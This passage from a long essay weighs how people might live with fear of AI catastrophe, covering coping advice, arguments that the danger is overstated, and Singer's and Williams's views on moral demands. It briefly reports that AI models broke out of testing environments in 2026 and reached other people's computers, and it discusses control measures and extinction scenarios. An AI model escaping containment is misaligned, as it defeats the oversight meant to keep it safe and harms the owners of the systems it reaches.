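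Elmore has a stake in her account because she needs patient volunteers. One reader asked whether it meant that nobody should work on the possibility that AI becomes dangerous very soon. She asked in reply whether such people were really working on it, or were panicking and talking themselves out of anything that would take time. That is a fair question to ask an individual, but it doesn't show that urgent projects are a mistake. If a government will vote on an AI law in six weeks, a campaigner may be right to give up her weekends until then.

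### Preparing when nobody is sure what helps

Someone who stops panicking about AI still has to decide what to do. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, finished a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He ended the series with *Call to Vigilance*, in which he explained that he couldn't honestly make the usual call to action because too many questions remained about which actions would help and which would do harm.

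He asks readers to take whatever "robustly good" actions they can now, roughly those that look helpful on almost any reasonable view of what is coming, and otherwise to prepare to do more later. They might learn about AI or national security policy, move their careers towards relevant work when a chance arises, or get to know other people who are concerned. He also offered a form where readers could describe their skills, because he and his colleagues often needed a particular kind of person for a job and didn't know who was available.

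Robustness matters for, say, a civil servant in 2021 who believes Karnofsky and wants to act at once. She could press her government to build a powerful AI so that a responsible country gets there first, which might make the world safer or might speed up a race. If she instead spends the year learning how AI systems work and meeting the officials who will regulate them, she will be more useful in either case.

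This vigilance is very different from the hypervigilance Greenberg describes, since it means being ready, which doesn't require feeling threatened all day. Karnofsky still reports a mixture of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance. He says the thought of the most important century makes him somewhat want to vomit, and he takes the feeling as a reason to sit down and think. His advice becomes less useful as the danger gets closer, because preparation only helps if there is time to use it. A reader who thought in 2021 that there was an even chance of having until 2060 could sensibly start a long degree, but one who now expects the decisive years to come before 2030 has much less reason to.

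### Yudkowsky's three methods

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares later led, is far more pessimistic than Karnofsky and thinks the world is on course to end. When journalists ask how he copes, he usually replies that he has a great distaste for drama and remembers that it's not about him. In December 2025 he gave a longer answer in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, but warned that almost nobody could copy his methods.

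One way Yudkowsky avoids living in alarm is to treat himself as a character he is writing. Going mad as the world ends is a cliché, and he thinks a good author wouldn't write an intelligent character that way, because the character would gain nothing by making his own distress worse. He refuses to write himself that way either. He says he began shaping his own character like this at about nine, when he decided not to become the embittered clever boy a lazy author would have made him.

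Yudkowsky also tries to avoid making the end of the world a story about himself. Long before modern AI, he met someone who believed they were about to build a machine as intelligent as a person. After talking to him, this person began agonising over having almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky rolled his eyes, because the person had just found a new way to be the main character. He had himself tried, as a teenager, to speed up the creation of self-improving AI. He worked out what he had got wrong and changed his approach, but saw no point in making a show of regret when there was work to do.

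Yudkowsky also simply decides to stay sane, and he explains how such a decision can work. To get out of bed, he can picture himself getting up in a few seconds and let that picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan. He thinks people can adopt harmful plans in the same way. Someone who keeps telling themselves that it would be natural to fall apart when the next alarming AI system appears may be rehearsing a collapse they will later carry out, and Yudkowsky refuses to do this. He insists that he isn't lying to himself about what is likely to happen. He accepts that the method won't stop a hot stove from hurting, and he thinks medication will probably do more than clear thinking for someone whose brain chemistry is at fault.

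People do sometimes lash out or make reckless decisions because they think the situation excuses them, so the account of rehearsal is plausible for that behavior. It is less plausible for dread like Marta's, since she didn't expect to start waking at four and would gladly stop.

### Why expecting the worst need not mean despair

Yudkowsky is deeply pessimistic about humanity's survival, but he rejects despair, partly because his feelings matter very little to him compared with what is happening to the world, so dwelling on them would mean attending to the wrong thing. He has also recommended, half in jest, that people aim to "die with dignity". *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) quotes him telling readers not to stake all their emotion on survival, which they probably won't get, but to aim for dignity, which they can earn by doing things that would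 improve humanity's chances. He thinks aiming for dignity also leaves people better placed if he is wrong about something fundamental.

Many readers thought the phrase sounded like giving up. Jeffrey Ladish, whose reply Scammell and DivineMango also include, preferred an expression from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A losing player should "play to their outs", which means working out which cards could still save the game and playing as if one will turn up. Ladish thought the two slogans recommended the same strategy and differed only in mood, but mood is important in a slogan meant to keep people working.

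Rodriguez has a simpler argument against despair. She accepts that her work can't help if humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, or if AI was never going to be dangerous. She lets herself be sad about the first possibility, then acts as though the outcome is still open, since that is the only case in which she can make a difference. Suppose, for illustration, that you think there is a 60% chance that catastrophe is unavoidable, a 30% chance that all will be well anyway, and a 10% chance that the outcome depends on what people do. Giving up would mean losing the chance to help in that last 10%.

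Rodriguez's argument shows that there is something to work for, but not how much to sacrifice for it, because you make the sacrifice in all three cases. Living in alarm also makes your life worse in every case. If catastrophe is unavoidable, alarm spoils your last good years, and if all was going to be well, it spoils good years for nothing. So the argument supports steady work that leaves room for a decent life better than it supports despair or panic.

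### The objection that calm is not a plan

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, whom another identifies as Kaj Sotala, thought it had missed the harder part of staying sane, which is knowing what to do. In the commenter's view, the end of the world is so unlike anything people have faced that they may not know what a sane response would be. Someone whose life's meaning came from leaving something behind, and who now expects nothing to be left, can avoid every dramatic gesture and still not know how to spend their days.

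Yudkowsky's answer was "Base plan: Stay still, die quietly." He said this was already better than going crazy, and that anyone who thought of something better could do that instead. He is right that people don't need a complete plan before they stop making things worse.

Another commenter replied that sanity is a much higher standard than not flailing. Sanity requires taking in new facts and acting sensibly on them, which contempt can prevent as easily as panic. A journalist who asks Yudkowsky how he copes may be giving him a chance to influence public opinion about AI, so brushing the question aside might be a mistake, even if he does it calmly. This seems right. Yudkowsky's methods may protect someone's ability to think, but Karnofsky and Salamon say more about how to use that ability.

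Gretta Duleba, a former therapist who works at the same institute as Yudkowsky, thinks many people don't need to find a plan for AI. In a speech, *For every ailment under the sun*, she advises separating the problems you can control from those you can't, and says the risk to humanity is mostly outside most people's control. They can still improve their own lives and those of the people around them, and she thinks these efforts matter even if they have nothing to do with AI.

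### Detaching mood from the state of the world

Soares, who argued that feelings can't keep up with large numbers, also argued against matching your mood to the state of the world. Many people behave as if they had a "grim-o-meter", a gauge of how bad things are, and felt obliged to keep their mood in line with it. This works for a film detective who grows more grim and determined as the danger to a kidnapped child increases. But the gauge has only seven settings, or perhaps twelve, and the world has billions of people, so an accurate gauge would stay at the maximum for life. If you rescaled it so that it could move, your mood would swing with events that have little to do with your day, such as a fall in demand in China.

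Soares therefore advises people to let how grim they feel depend on what is in front of them. They can become grim when a task is hard and needs determination, and relax when they have a chance to rest. They can face the worst things in the world, resolve to fight them, and then enjoy a picnic. In *Dark, Not Colorless*, he describes the aim as learning to live in a grim world without becoming grim.

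This is the opposite of Günther Anders's demand that people stretch their imaginations until they are afraid. Soares has the better case on daily mood, since people who are always as afraid as they can be can't use their fear to judge whether this week's news is worse than last week's. But people who never imagine the catastrophe may stop checking whether their plans still make sense. They could set aside an evening every few months to review them.

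Detaching is also harder than Soares makes it sound. Readers who agreed with him have asked for help because their moods still depended on how the world was going. One suggestion was to look for a hidden belief that feeling bad about a problem helps to solve it.

### Whether calm fits the facts

Rodriguez could consistently call constant fear proportionate to the truth and still turn down the imaginary dial, because her first answer was about whether the fear was fitting and her second was about whether it was useful. Greenberg's arguments about athletes and digestion give people pragmatic reasons to be less afraid, but they can't show that the fear is mistaken.

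Some people think alarm is mistaken. Scammell and DivineMango quote the writer Valentine as saying that if your body is in a state of emergency, and your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you are not perceiving reality accurately. This is a good objection to panic, which involves feeling that a danger is immediate, but a poor one to dread. A prisoner due to be executed in a month can't save himself by hurrying, yet his dread is accurate. Valentine also observes that rushing around won't solve the problem, but that is an objection to the usefulness of alarm rather than its accuracy.

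Even if dread can be a fitting response to the danger from AI, feeling calm doesn't show that a person has misjudged it. Greenberg points out that a few days after someone you love has died, you may eat breakfast without thinking about them and then be overwhelmed by grief in the afternoon. You still knew at breakfast that they were dead, so a feeling can come and go while the belief behind it stays the same.

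A person who never feels anything about the risk is a harder case. *On missing moods and tradeoffs*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the suspicion that people who lack the feeling a belief should bring may not really hold the belief. Its example is someone who says that restricting immigration is a lesser evil, even though open borders would lift many people out of poverty. If they really believed this, they ought to be anguished about the poverty. One reply is that people needn't agonise over a trade-off they have already settled. Many effective altruists, for example, decide once how much to give away and then stop thinking about it. Permanent calm about AI is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't believe in the danger, and their actions are better evidence. Someone who has left a well-paid job to work on AI safety probably does believe in it, even if they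 feel calm.

An emotion can also be fitting without being required. More than 150,000 people die every day, and grief would fit each of those deaths, but nobody is at fault for not grieving them all. It seems more reasonable to treat a fitting emotion as permitted. On that view, people who fear AI and people who believe in the danger but feel calm are both free of error, and both can decide how much fear to encourage in themselves based on how useful it is.

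Usefulness isn't the only consideration, though. Suppose a widower could take a pill that ended his grief by Monday, so that he could go back to work. Most of us would think he had lost something by taking it, even if all his beliefs about his wife stayed true, because grieving is part of having loved her. People who think AI may kill their children have a similar reason to keep some of their sorrow. Duleba has three children, and when she confronts the possibility that their lives will be cut short, she can barely breathe. She lets herself feel the pain, which peaks and then recedes because her body can't sustain it for long. Then she notices that her children are still here. She treats grieving as something she can do for a while, stop, and return to later. Her practice is a better answer to the charge of indifference than Yudkowsky's distaste for drama, although he too has written that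 it is rational to feel.

People can stay afraid even when they know the fear is useless, for example while waiting for a biopsy result. One reader told Yudkowsky that they didn't plan to go insane but were very anxious about everyone dying, and that nothing in his essay seemed to help directly with that. This reader had once had trouble sleeping and didn't know why until their girlfriend pointed out that they were reading *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk, in bed. They gave up the book and slept fine again.

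## The case that high-stakes framing distorts

Greenberg and Soares largely accept the usual description of the danger from AI and ask how to live with it. Other critics reject the description. They charge that high-stakes framing is false, that people believe it for reasons unrelated to its truth, or that it damages the thinking of those who accept it. You can accept one charge without the others. Valentine, for example, who used to work at the Center for Applied Rationality, thinks many people use the danger from AI to keep themselves alarmed, but also thinks there is a real concern.

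### AI as a normal technology

The best-known rival description of AI comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so AI could be normal in their sense and still change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

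They expect the changes to take decades, because inventing a technology is only the start. Narayanan separates the stages in slides with the same title. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. A few people adopt the products early, and everyone else adapts to them later. A model can do well on tests long before anyone has built something useful with it. Similarly, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they had redesigned the whole factory, which took decades.

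Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI system can do from how much power it has. A system gets power when people give it access to bank accounts, laboratories or weapons. People can limit that access to what the system needs, monitor the system, and install automatic shut-offs. Companies also have reason to try a system on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones. In the classic story, a machine destroys humanity by taking a badly worded instruction literally. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would have given so much power to a machine that couldn't understand a simple request.

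If they are right, Marta, the chemistry teacher, should expect AI to change how she teaches over the next few decades, but she has no special reason to wake at four in the morning worrying about it.

Those who believe the danger is real dispute nearly every step of this argument. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, denies that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can rely on controlling a system whose aims they haven't got right. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, claims that events have already falsified some of the essay's predictions or soon will. It points to forecasting and persuasion, two tasks at which Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect AI to do much better than trained people. It grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

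That concession matters less than it might seem, because the argument that AI could cause extinction depends more on whether people can control it than on how quickly offices adopt software. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments, so ordinary safeguards had failed at two of the companies best placed to use them. Peter Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that security experts think such incidents justify tighter oversight, not panic. People usually treat a normal technology this way, just as a bank that loses money to thieves buys a better vault. People who fear extinction would answer that the bank can learn from a robbery only if it survives, and that nobody might get a second chance with a much more capable system.

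Narayanan and Kapoor don't plan for superintelligence because they reject "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from ordinary to vastly superhuman in a short time. In a passage quoted in a review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, they say that people at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but couldn't have predicted computers. They think people will be better able to prepare for superintelligence if and when it comes. Waiting until then is reasonable if superintelligence takes twenty years to arrive, but it would be reckless if the change took only six months.

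The essay dates from April 2025, before the strongest systems of that year and the next. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, the two authors stood by it and found it strange that disappointment with one product, GPT-5, had won them so many readers. It would be equally strange to become frightened because of one product. Later in 2025 they signed a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project, agreeing that very strong AI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. So the two sides mostly disagree about whether it will arrive soon. In May 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) still called whether AI is normal the fundamental question.

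### What Marcus and Pinker deny

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, answered Coxon within two days. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told the CNN presenter and everyone else not to worry about extinction by 2030. He defended Coxon against lies about his career. He thought Coxon was well placed to report what people inside the companies think, but considered some of his claims speculative and others outside his expertise.

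Marcus's headline is less reassuring than a worried reader might hope, because Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% runs to 2036. Someone could agree with Marcus about 2030 and still think the following six years dangerous. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes an earlier reaction from Marcus, who said Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but gave a "plausible" account of dangerous thinking at the two companies. The article takes this to mean that the extinction warning is "not implausible" either, which goes further than Marcus did.

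Marcus's view has changed little since 2023. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he asked why anyone who really believed in the danger was working on AI, a challenge that doesn't apply to Coxon, who has stopped.

Talking Points Memo also objects that insiders who name a probability of extinction have no method for estimating it, and that most know little about the fields their extinction scenarios depend on. The complaint is fair, since the claim that AI will design a pandemic that kills everyone is about virology as well as computers. But if the insiders' estimates are worthless, people should ignore them, not assume that the real probability is close to zero.

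The psychologist Steven Pinker has a more theoretical objection. He thinks people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit, whereas any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass people. He adds that Pinker has doubted further progress at every stage since GPT-2 in 2019. This reply works against the complaint about a single quantity, but it doesn't address the need for experiments, which take time however intelligent the experimenter is, just as a clever chemist still has to wait for a reaction to finish. That need might slow a dangerous AI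 without making it safe.

### Belief that flatters the believer

In 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He asks his audience to imagine visitors in robes who announce that a UFO is coming. Even if you question them for an hour and can't fault their arguments, he thinks you should still notice the robes, because your experience of cults is also evidence. He sees similar warning signs among people who fear superintelligence. Their theory makes programmers the most important people in history, and many of them also hope that the right kind of AI will let them live forever.

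Several years before ChatGPT, a mathematician who had considered working on AI safety described feeling the same attraction. Skill with computers already offered money, enjoyable work and respect, and AI safety seemed to add the one thing missing, cosmic significance. The mathematician also distrusted the language people use about AI. If you call a "self-driving car" a "pre-driven car", it sounds less like a driver with intentions and more like a bridge that engineers may have built badly. The mathematician found no argument for the danger that remained convincing after this kind of rewording.

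Parts of both texts are out of date. Cegłowski compared AI risk to string theory, as an absorbing subject that nobody could test by experiment. Researchers can now give a model a task and watch whether it leaves its testing environment. The translation is also less effective than it used to be. Describing the incidents of 2026 as "fitted models producing output that gained access to other people's computers" wouldn't make them any more acceptable to the owners of those computers.

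The wish for significance explains why an ambitious programmer might believe in the danger too easily, but not why a nurse with no part in preventing it would believe. People also have wishes that favour disbelief. An engineer wants to keep a well-paid job at an AI company, and a father wants to think his children will grow up. Talking Points Memo noticed left-leaning critics reflexively dismissing Coxon's warning as another industry attempt to scare people. Ball makes a version of that accusation, but the worry is older than the companies, since the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about whether people could control an ultraintelligent machine. *AI as a psychosocial singularity* assumes that everyone's thinking about AI is distorted and asks only how.

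How someone came to hold a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Suppose a man watches a film about carbon monoxide poisoning and becomes convinced that his boiler is leaking. The film is poor evidence of a leak, but the boiler may be leaking anyway, and he can find out only by testing it.

The origin of a belief affects how much it should persuade other people. If ten neighbours fear their boilers because they saw the same film, their agreement is no evidence about yours. Many people believe AI is dangerous partly because so many intelligent people who study the danger are worried. Their worry is weaker evidence than it looks, because most people who never found the arguments convincing didn't go on to study them. The optimism of people who chose to build AI is weaker evidence for the same reason.

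### Failed prophecies

Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, thinks most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety have the same form as a man's claim that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 200 years, perhaps in 20. The man says there will be heaven on earth if people have prepared properly, and otherwise everyone will die. Briggs gives arguments of this form almost no weight because people have heard many such claims and all of them have been wrong. An essay from the Social Science Research Council mentions a catalogue of more than 200 public predictions of the end of the world, most of them Jewish, Christian or Muslim.

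If all you knew about a prediction was that 200 like it had failed, a traditional rule of thumb (Laplace's rule of succession) would give it a chance of:

1 / (200 + 2) ≈ 0.5%

This is far below Hubinger's estimate, but it would still be alarming as a chance of extinction. The figure also depends on which list you use. Including another 800 religious prophecies would lower it to 0.1% without providing any information about AI.

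Readers answered Briggs's list with counterexamples. A physicist who warned in 1942 that atomic bombs were coming would have sounded like a prophet, and so would a doctor who warned in January 2020 that a new virus could kill millions. By 1519 the Aztecs had good reason to distrust their priests' predictions, but that year men with guns landed on the coast. Briggs replied that he meant only predictions of a godlike being who brings paradise or death. But we can tell whether AI belongs in that category or with threats like the atomic bomb only by looking at AI itself.

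Past failures are also an unreliable way to judge predictions of extinction, because nobody would be alive to record one that came true. This doesn't excuse failed predictions of smaller disasters, which many people would have survived.

A long record of false alarms can also explain why people disbelieve a true one. Most people can't check a complicated argument, and they have learned that a clever person can make almost anything sound convincing. Ignoring such arguments usually serves them well, but it also means they would ignore a sound one.

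### Why the least understood risks stay frightening

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, has a subtler explanation that doesn't require anyone to be biased. Suppose six possible catastrophes each seem at first to have a 10% chance of being a major threat. Researchers study five of them closely and find that none is a major threat. They can't assess the sixth clearly, so they leave it at 10%. It now looks much worse than the others, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

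In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Garfinkel (2022) thinks AI may be the sixth. Climate researchers can use tested models, past temperature records and precise concepts such as sea level. When he wrote, people studying AI had to rely on rough analogies, abstract arguments about "intelligence" and "objectives", and the behaviour of programs that played video games.

He doesn't conclude that anyone should worry less. Clarity would probably be reassuring, but until people have it they can't rule out that it would make them much more frightened. So it can be rational to worry most about AI now while expecting to look over-worried later. One commenter thought 10% far too high a starting point. If 99 in 100 such scares end up at 1% and the other turns out to be certain doom, the figure on first hearing should be:

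0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 2%

Garfinkel replied that he meant 10% only for the few most plausible threats, such as overpopulation as it looked in the 1960s and 70s. A scare about honeybee collapse should usually start below 1%.

When the evidence about AI risk is weak, people stay close to their initial estimates, whether those were high or low. Some start with a probability near 50% that AI will kill everyone and ask for evidence that it won't. Others, including Garfinkel, start with a low probability and wait for an argument to raise it. Each group thinks the other is being unreasonable.

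AI has become easier to study since 2022, which by Garfinkel's reasoning should probably have calmed the people who study it most closely. But in August 2026 Anthropic said it had become less confident that the risk of catastrophe from automated AI research was low. This is mild evidence that the sixth catastrophe won't follow the pattern of the other five, since it is one company's view of one danger and researchers still don't understand AI nearly as well as the climate.

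### Pascal's mugging

Some critics think people fear AI only because they multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. They compare the argument to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky described in 2007. A stranger asks you for $5 and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill 10^30 people (a 1 followed by 30 zeros). You think there is only one chance in 10^20 that he is telling the truth. The expected number of deaths if you keep your money is:

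10^30 × 10^−20 = 10^10

That is 10 billion deaths, which seems too many to risk to save $5. If you assign his threat a lower probability, he can threaten more people. Hardly anyone thinks you should pay, though philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

The odds people give for an AI catastrophe are much higher than those in Pascal's mugging. Axios mentions 10%, 20% and sometimes much higher. Nobody would call it Pascal's mugging if an engineer said a bridge had a 10% chance of collapsing. The comparison fails at far lower odds too. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, and governments routinely regulate smaller dangers than that. Believers may be wrong about the probability, but that would be an ordinary mistake about evidence.

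The comparison has more force when it concerns what one person can change. The chance that your career prevents extinction is much smaller than the chance of extinction. Multiplying it by the 8 billion people now alive gives the number of lives you could expect to save:

| Chance that one career prevents extinction | Expected lives saved |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
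| 1 in 8 billion | 1 |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.008 |
| 1 in 10^20 | 0.00000000008 |

Suppose you could either work on AI or save 100 lives by giving to a malaria charity. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, working on AI would save more lives in expectation only if your chance of preventing extinction were above 1 in 80 million. Below 1 in 8 billion, you would expect to save less than one life, and you could justify the career only by counting enormous numbers of future people. At that point the argument does resemble Pascal's mugging, because it uses a guess about the size of the future to make up for a probability too small for anyone to estimate. You also couldn't tell whether your work was more likely to prevent extinction or to cause it.

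The mathematician who gave up on AI safety noticed a habit that makes this easy to miss. People write the number of possible future lives as a power of ten but write probabilities as percentages. A 0.0001% chance looks absurdly small, so they don't consider anything smaller, yet multiplying it by 10^50 lives still gives a gigantic number. The mathematician thought the true chance that AI safety work succeeds might be below 10^−50. That is roughly the chance of picking one particular atom at random from the whole Earth, and nobody knows enough about AI to be that sure the work will fail. Percentages can also mislead sceptics, because 1% is easy to round down to nothing.

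### How much future there is to lose

Even with reasonable probabilities, people may overestimate what is at stake. David Thorstad, a philosopher, makes this case in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), and the core of it takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose each century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity has the same chance, r, of going extinct in every century. Getting through the present century is then worth:

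v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v / r

If r is 20%, for example, survival is worth five centuries. Now suppose people manage to cut this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of survival rises by f × r, so they gain:

f × r × (v / r) = f × v

If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth a tenth of the value of one century. The same proportional cut would be worth just as much if the risk were 50% or 1% in every century. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century, because the risk in later centuries would remain. So someone who thinks humanity will always live in great danger can't also claim that preventing extinction now would secure an astronomically valuable future.

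That claim depends on the danger being temporary. If the risk is 20% this century but falls to 0.01% in every later one, surviving this century gives humanity about 10,000 more centuries on average, and the same cut from 20% to 18% is worth about 200 centuries. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for such a fall. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), he adds that well-known estimates of the value of reducing existential risk assume far larger future populations than there is reason to expect, and ignore other dangers that could end humanity anyway. Correcting these mistakes reduces the estimates by many orders of magnitude.

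Many believers reply that the danger is temporary, because an AI that did what people wanted could protect them from most other threats. This is possible, but it requires AI to turn out extremely well, which people with a high p(doom) consider hard to achieve. Thorstad's own result gives them a better reply. A tenth of a century's value is a tenth of everything good in the lives of everyone who will live during that century, which is plenty to care about. His argument weakens the claim that AI matters more than every other cause, but a mother's fear for her children doesn't depend on the value of the next 10,000 centuries.

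### Fear in search of a reason

Valentine's complaint would stand even if all the arguments about AI were sound. He recalls that in 2015 and 2016 everything he did felt epic, and even the way his organisation dealt with garbage at its workshops seemed to affect whether humanity would survive. At other times he collapsed into despair. In 2022 he compared this to alcoholism, because he thinks some people use thoughts about the end of the world as an alcoholic uses drink, to avoid a feeling they can't bear. In his view, their bodies are in a state of alarm for reasons unrelated to AI, and thinking about AI gives them an explanation for the alarm and keeps it going. He advised them to pause when such thoughts came, notice what they were feeling in their bodies, and carry on with their day.

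Some readers recognised themselves, and one wished they had read it in 2018. Others who had believed in the danger for years didn't see themselves in the description. Several objected that Valentine had made it impossible to disagree with him by saying that people who felt stressed about AI were hallucinating, and that needing to know what to do about the real danger was a sign of the addiction. You could say the same to anyone who cares strongly about anything, including a baseball team. Unbearable feelings can also produce disbelief, since people can escape a terrifying thought by deciding it's silly.

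Valentine had become more careful by 2025, when he wrote *Consider chilling out in 2028*. In it, he grants that the reasoning about AI contains sound logic and a real concern, and says he isn't sure his explanation is right. He accepts that people who are confident about the danger may reasonably ignore him, because his idea is so hard to disprove. He compares the mood among people who fear AI to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but is really looping. He suggests that if things feel much the same in 2028 as they did in 2025, people should stop and reconsider their focus on doom.

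The first reply disputed the date, arguing that most people with short timelines thought the most likely period was about 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would tell them little. An eventful 2028 might not settle much either, because Valentine expects the danger always to seem to be growing. The incidents of 2026 fit his explanation, but they also fit the view that the danger is in fact growing.

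People can check their fear more usefully by watching how they respond to good news. If researchers find a better way to control AI systems, someone whose fear follows the evidence should feel at least a little relief. Someone who instead feels irritated and immediately looks for a way to dismiss the result has some reason to wonder whether Valentine's description fits them.

### One dread for many outcomes

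The word "doom" makes it easier for fear to outlast the reasons for it. One writer who used to give a p(doom) of 12% in private explained in 2025 why they had stopped giving any figure in public. "Doom" can mean machines killing everyone, populations shrinking because states no longer need human workers and soldiers, or a comfortable life in which machines do everything better and nobody needs anybody else. Someone persuaded that one of these won't happen can transfer their anxiety to another, which helps to explain why arguments about AI rarely change how people feel.

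The same writer thinks campaigners exploit the confusion. They ask an opponent for a p(doom), and if the answer is, say, 5%, they ask how the opponent can justify gambling with everyone's lives. They portray anyone who still doesn't support a ban on AI research as a monster. Yet someone in 1900 could have given a 20% chance of disaster from the greenhouse effect without having to support a ban on industrial machinery. The right response would have depended on which disaster they had in mind, how fast it would come and what could still be done later.

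People also disagree about how bad each outcome would be. The writer would consider it an atrocity if machines killed us, but thinks the future might keep 70% of its value if those machines had minds much like ours and went on to settle the universe. Most parents would put the figure much lower.

Believers can fairly answer that it makes sense to worry about several outcomes at once. A patient facing surgery may feel a single fear that covers infection, bleeding and a bad reaction to the anaesthetic. But ruling out one outcome should lower the total probability. Suppose your 10% consists of a 4% chance of extinction, a 3% chance of permanent rule by machines and a 3% chance of slow decline. If you become convinced that extinction is impossible, your total should fall to about 6%. If it stays at 10%, you probably started with the dread and chose a number to match it.

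Reassurance can also outlast the reasons for it. A person may say that AI can't reason, then that it can reason but can't act, then that it can act but people will always control it, and remain equally calm throughout. Marta, whose dread outlasted her belief, might ask herself whether she is still afraid of extinction. If she now wakes at four worrying that her pupils won't find work, she needs to know about jobs, and another argument about p(doom) won't help her.

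## The case that a person may put ordinary life first

A woman can accept Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and still spend her Saturdays driving her daughter to swimming competitions. People who defend her choice needn't play down the danger or deny that she could help reduce it. They think she may give most of her care to her family, friends and work even so. Whether they are right depends on how much a person can be morally required to do, a question whose modern debate began in response to a famine.

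### The demanding view

In November 1971 about nine million refugees from East Bengal needed food, shelter and medical care. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Peter Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries could not justify how little they were doing to help. His principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, if you walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, you ought to wade in, even though your clothes will get muddy. Singer thinks your duty is the same if the child is ten thousand miles away, or if other people are standing round the pond doing nothing.

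Even if £5 from everyone would be enough to look after all the refugees, Singer argues that you should give more, because most people won't give and stopping at £5 would leave people hungry whom you could have fed. He concludes that, as the world is, we ought to work full time to relieve great suffering, though he allows that people who wear themselves out become less effective.

Hardly anything is comparable in importance to the deaths of 8 billion people, so the principle looks even more demanding when applied to extinction. The passer-by at the pond knows how to save the child, whereas one person may have almost no power over what happens with AI. But under the principle, the swimmer's mother still couldn't keep her Saturdays. When critics said that famine relief was pointless without population control, Singer answered that they should support population control instead. By the same reasoning,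 someone who can't do anything about AI should work just as hard on malaria.

Singer's argument is about what people do. Someone who campaigned full time would satisfy it even if they were cheerful, and lying awake every night would not help to satisfy it. The argument therefore supports only the part of intense concern that involves major decisions.

Singer also offered a milder principle, which asks people to give up only things with no moral significance, such as fashionable clothes. It would probably not require giving up the Saturdays, since a daughter's happiness matters morally. He later decided that the principle was too weak, because people can avoid it by calling whatever they enjoy significant. The philosopher John Arthur had objected that we are entitled to give our own interests extra weight because they are ours. Singer accepted that life may go better for everyone if people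 mainly run their own affairs, but he thought extreme evils like starvation override that arrangement. If starvation does, extinction surely would too. Anyone defending ordinary life against Singer therefore has to show that the freedom to live it is justified by more than its general benefits.

### Williams on integrity

In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), Smart defended utilitarianism, the view that people should always do whatever produces the most happiness overall. Bernard Williams opposed it and described two men. George is an unemployed chemist with young children who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener man will take the job and make the weapons more dangerous. Jim arrives in a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain will free nineteen of them if Jim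 shoots one himself.

A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams thought this was wrong about George and probably right about Jim, but he denied that either answer was obvious. He objected that utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what others do as for what they do themselves. If George has to drop his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans change which choice produces the most utility, he can no longer act from the commitments that make him who he is. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

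Someone who fears AI and is offered a job at an AI company is in a position much like George's, since the company may hire someone who worries less if she refuses. Williams gives her a reason to refuse anyway. His view also conflicts with Soares's advice to trust multiplication over feelings. Williams argues that to treat your moral feelings as if they were outside you is to lose "in the most literal way, one's integrity" (quoted in Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”*).

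This protection has limits. If Jim should probably shoot to save nineteen people, integrity can't always take priority when billions of lives are at stake. Williams was also defending the commitments a person's life is built around. He gives a devoted nurse a reason to stay in nursing, but not much reason to spend the evening on a television series she doesn't like. And a mother whose life is built around her children isn't abandoning that commitment if she campaigns to keep them alive, even if she misses some evenings with them because of it.

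### Wolf on moral saints

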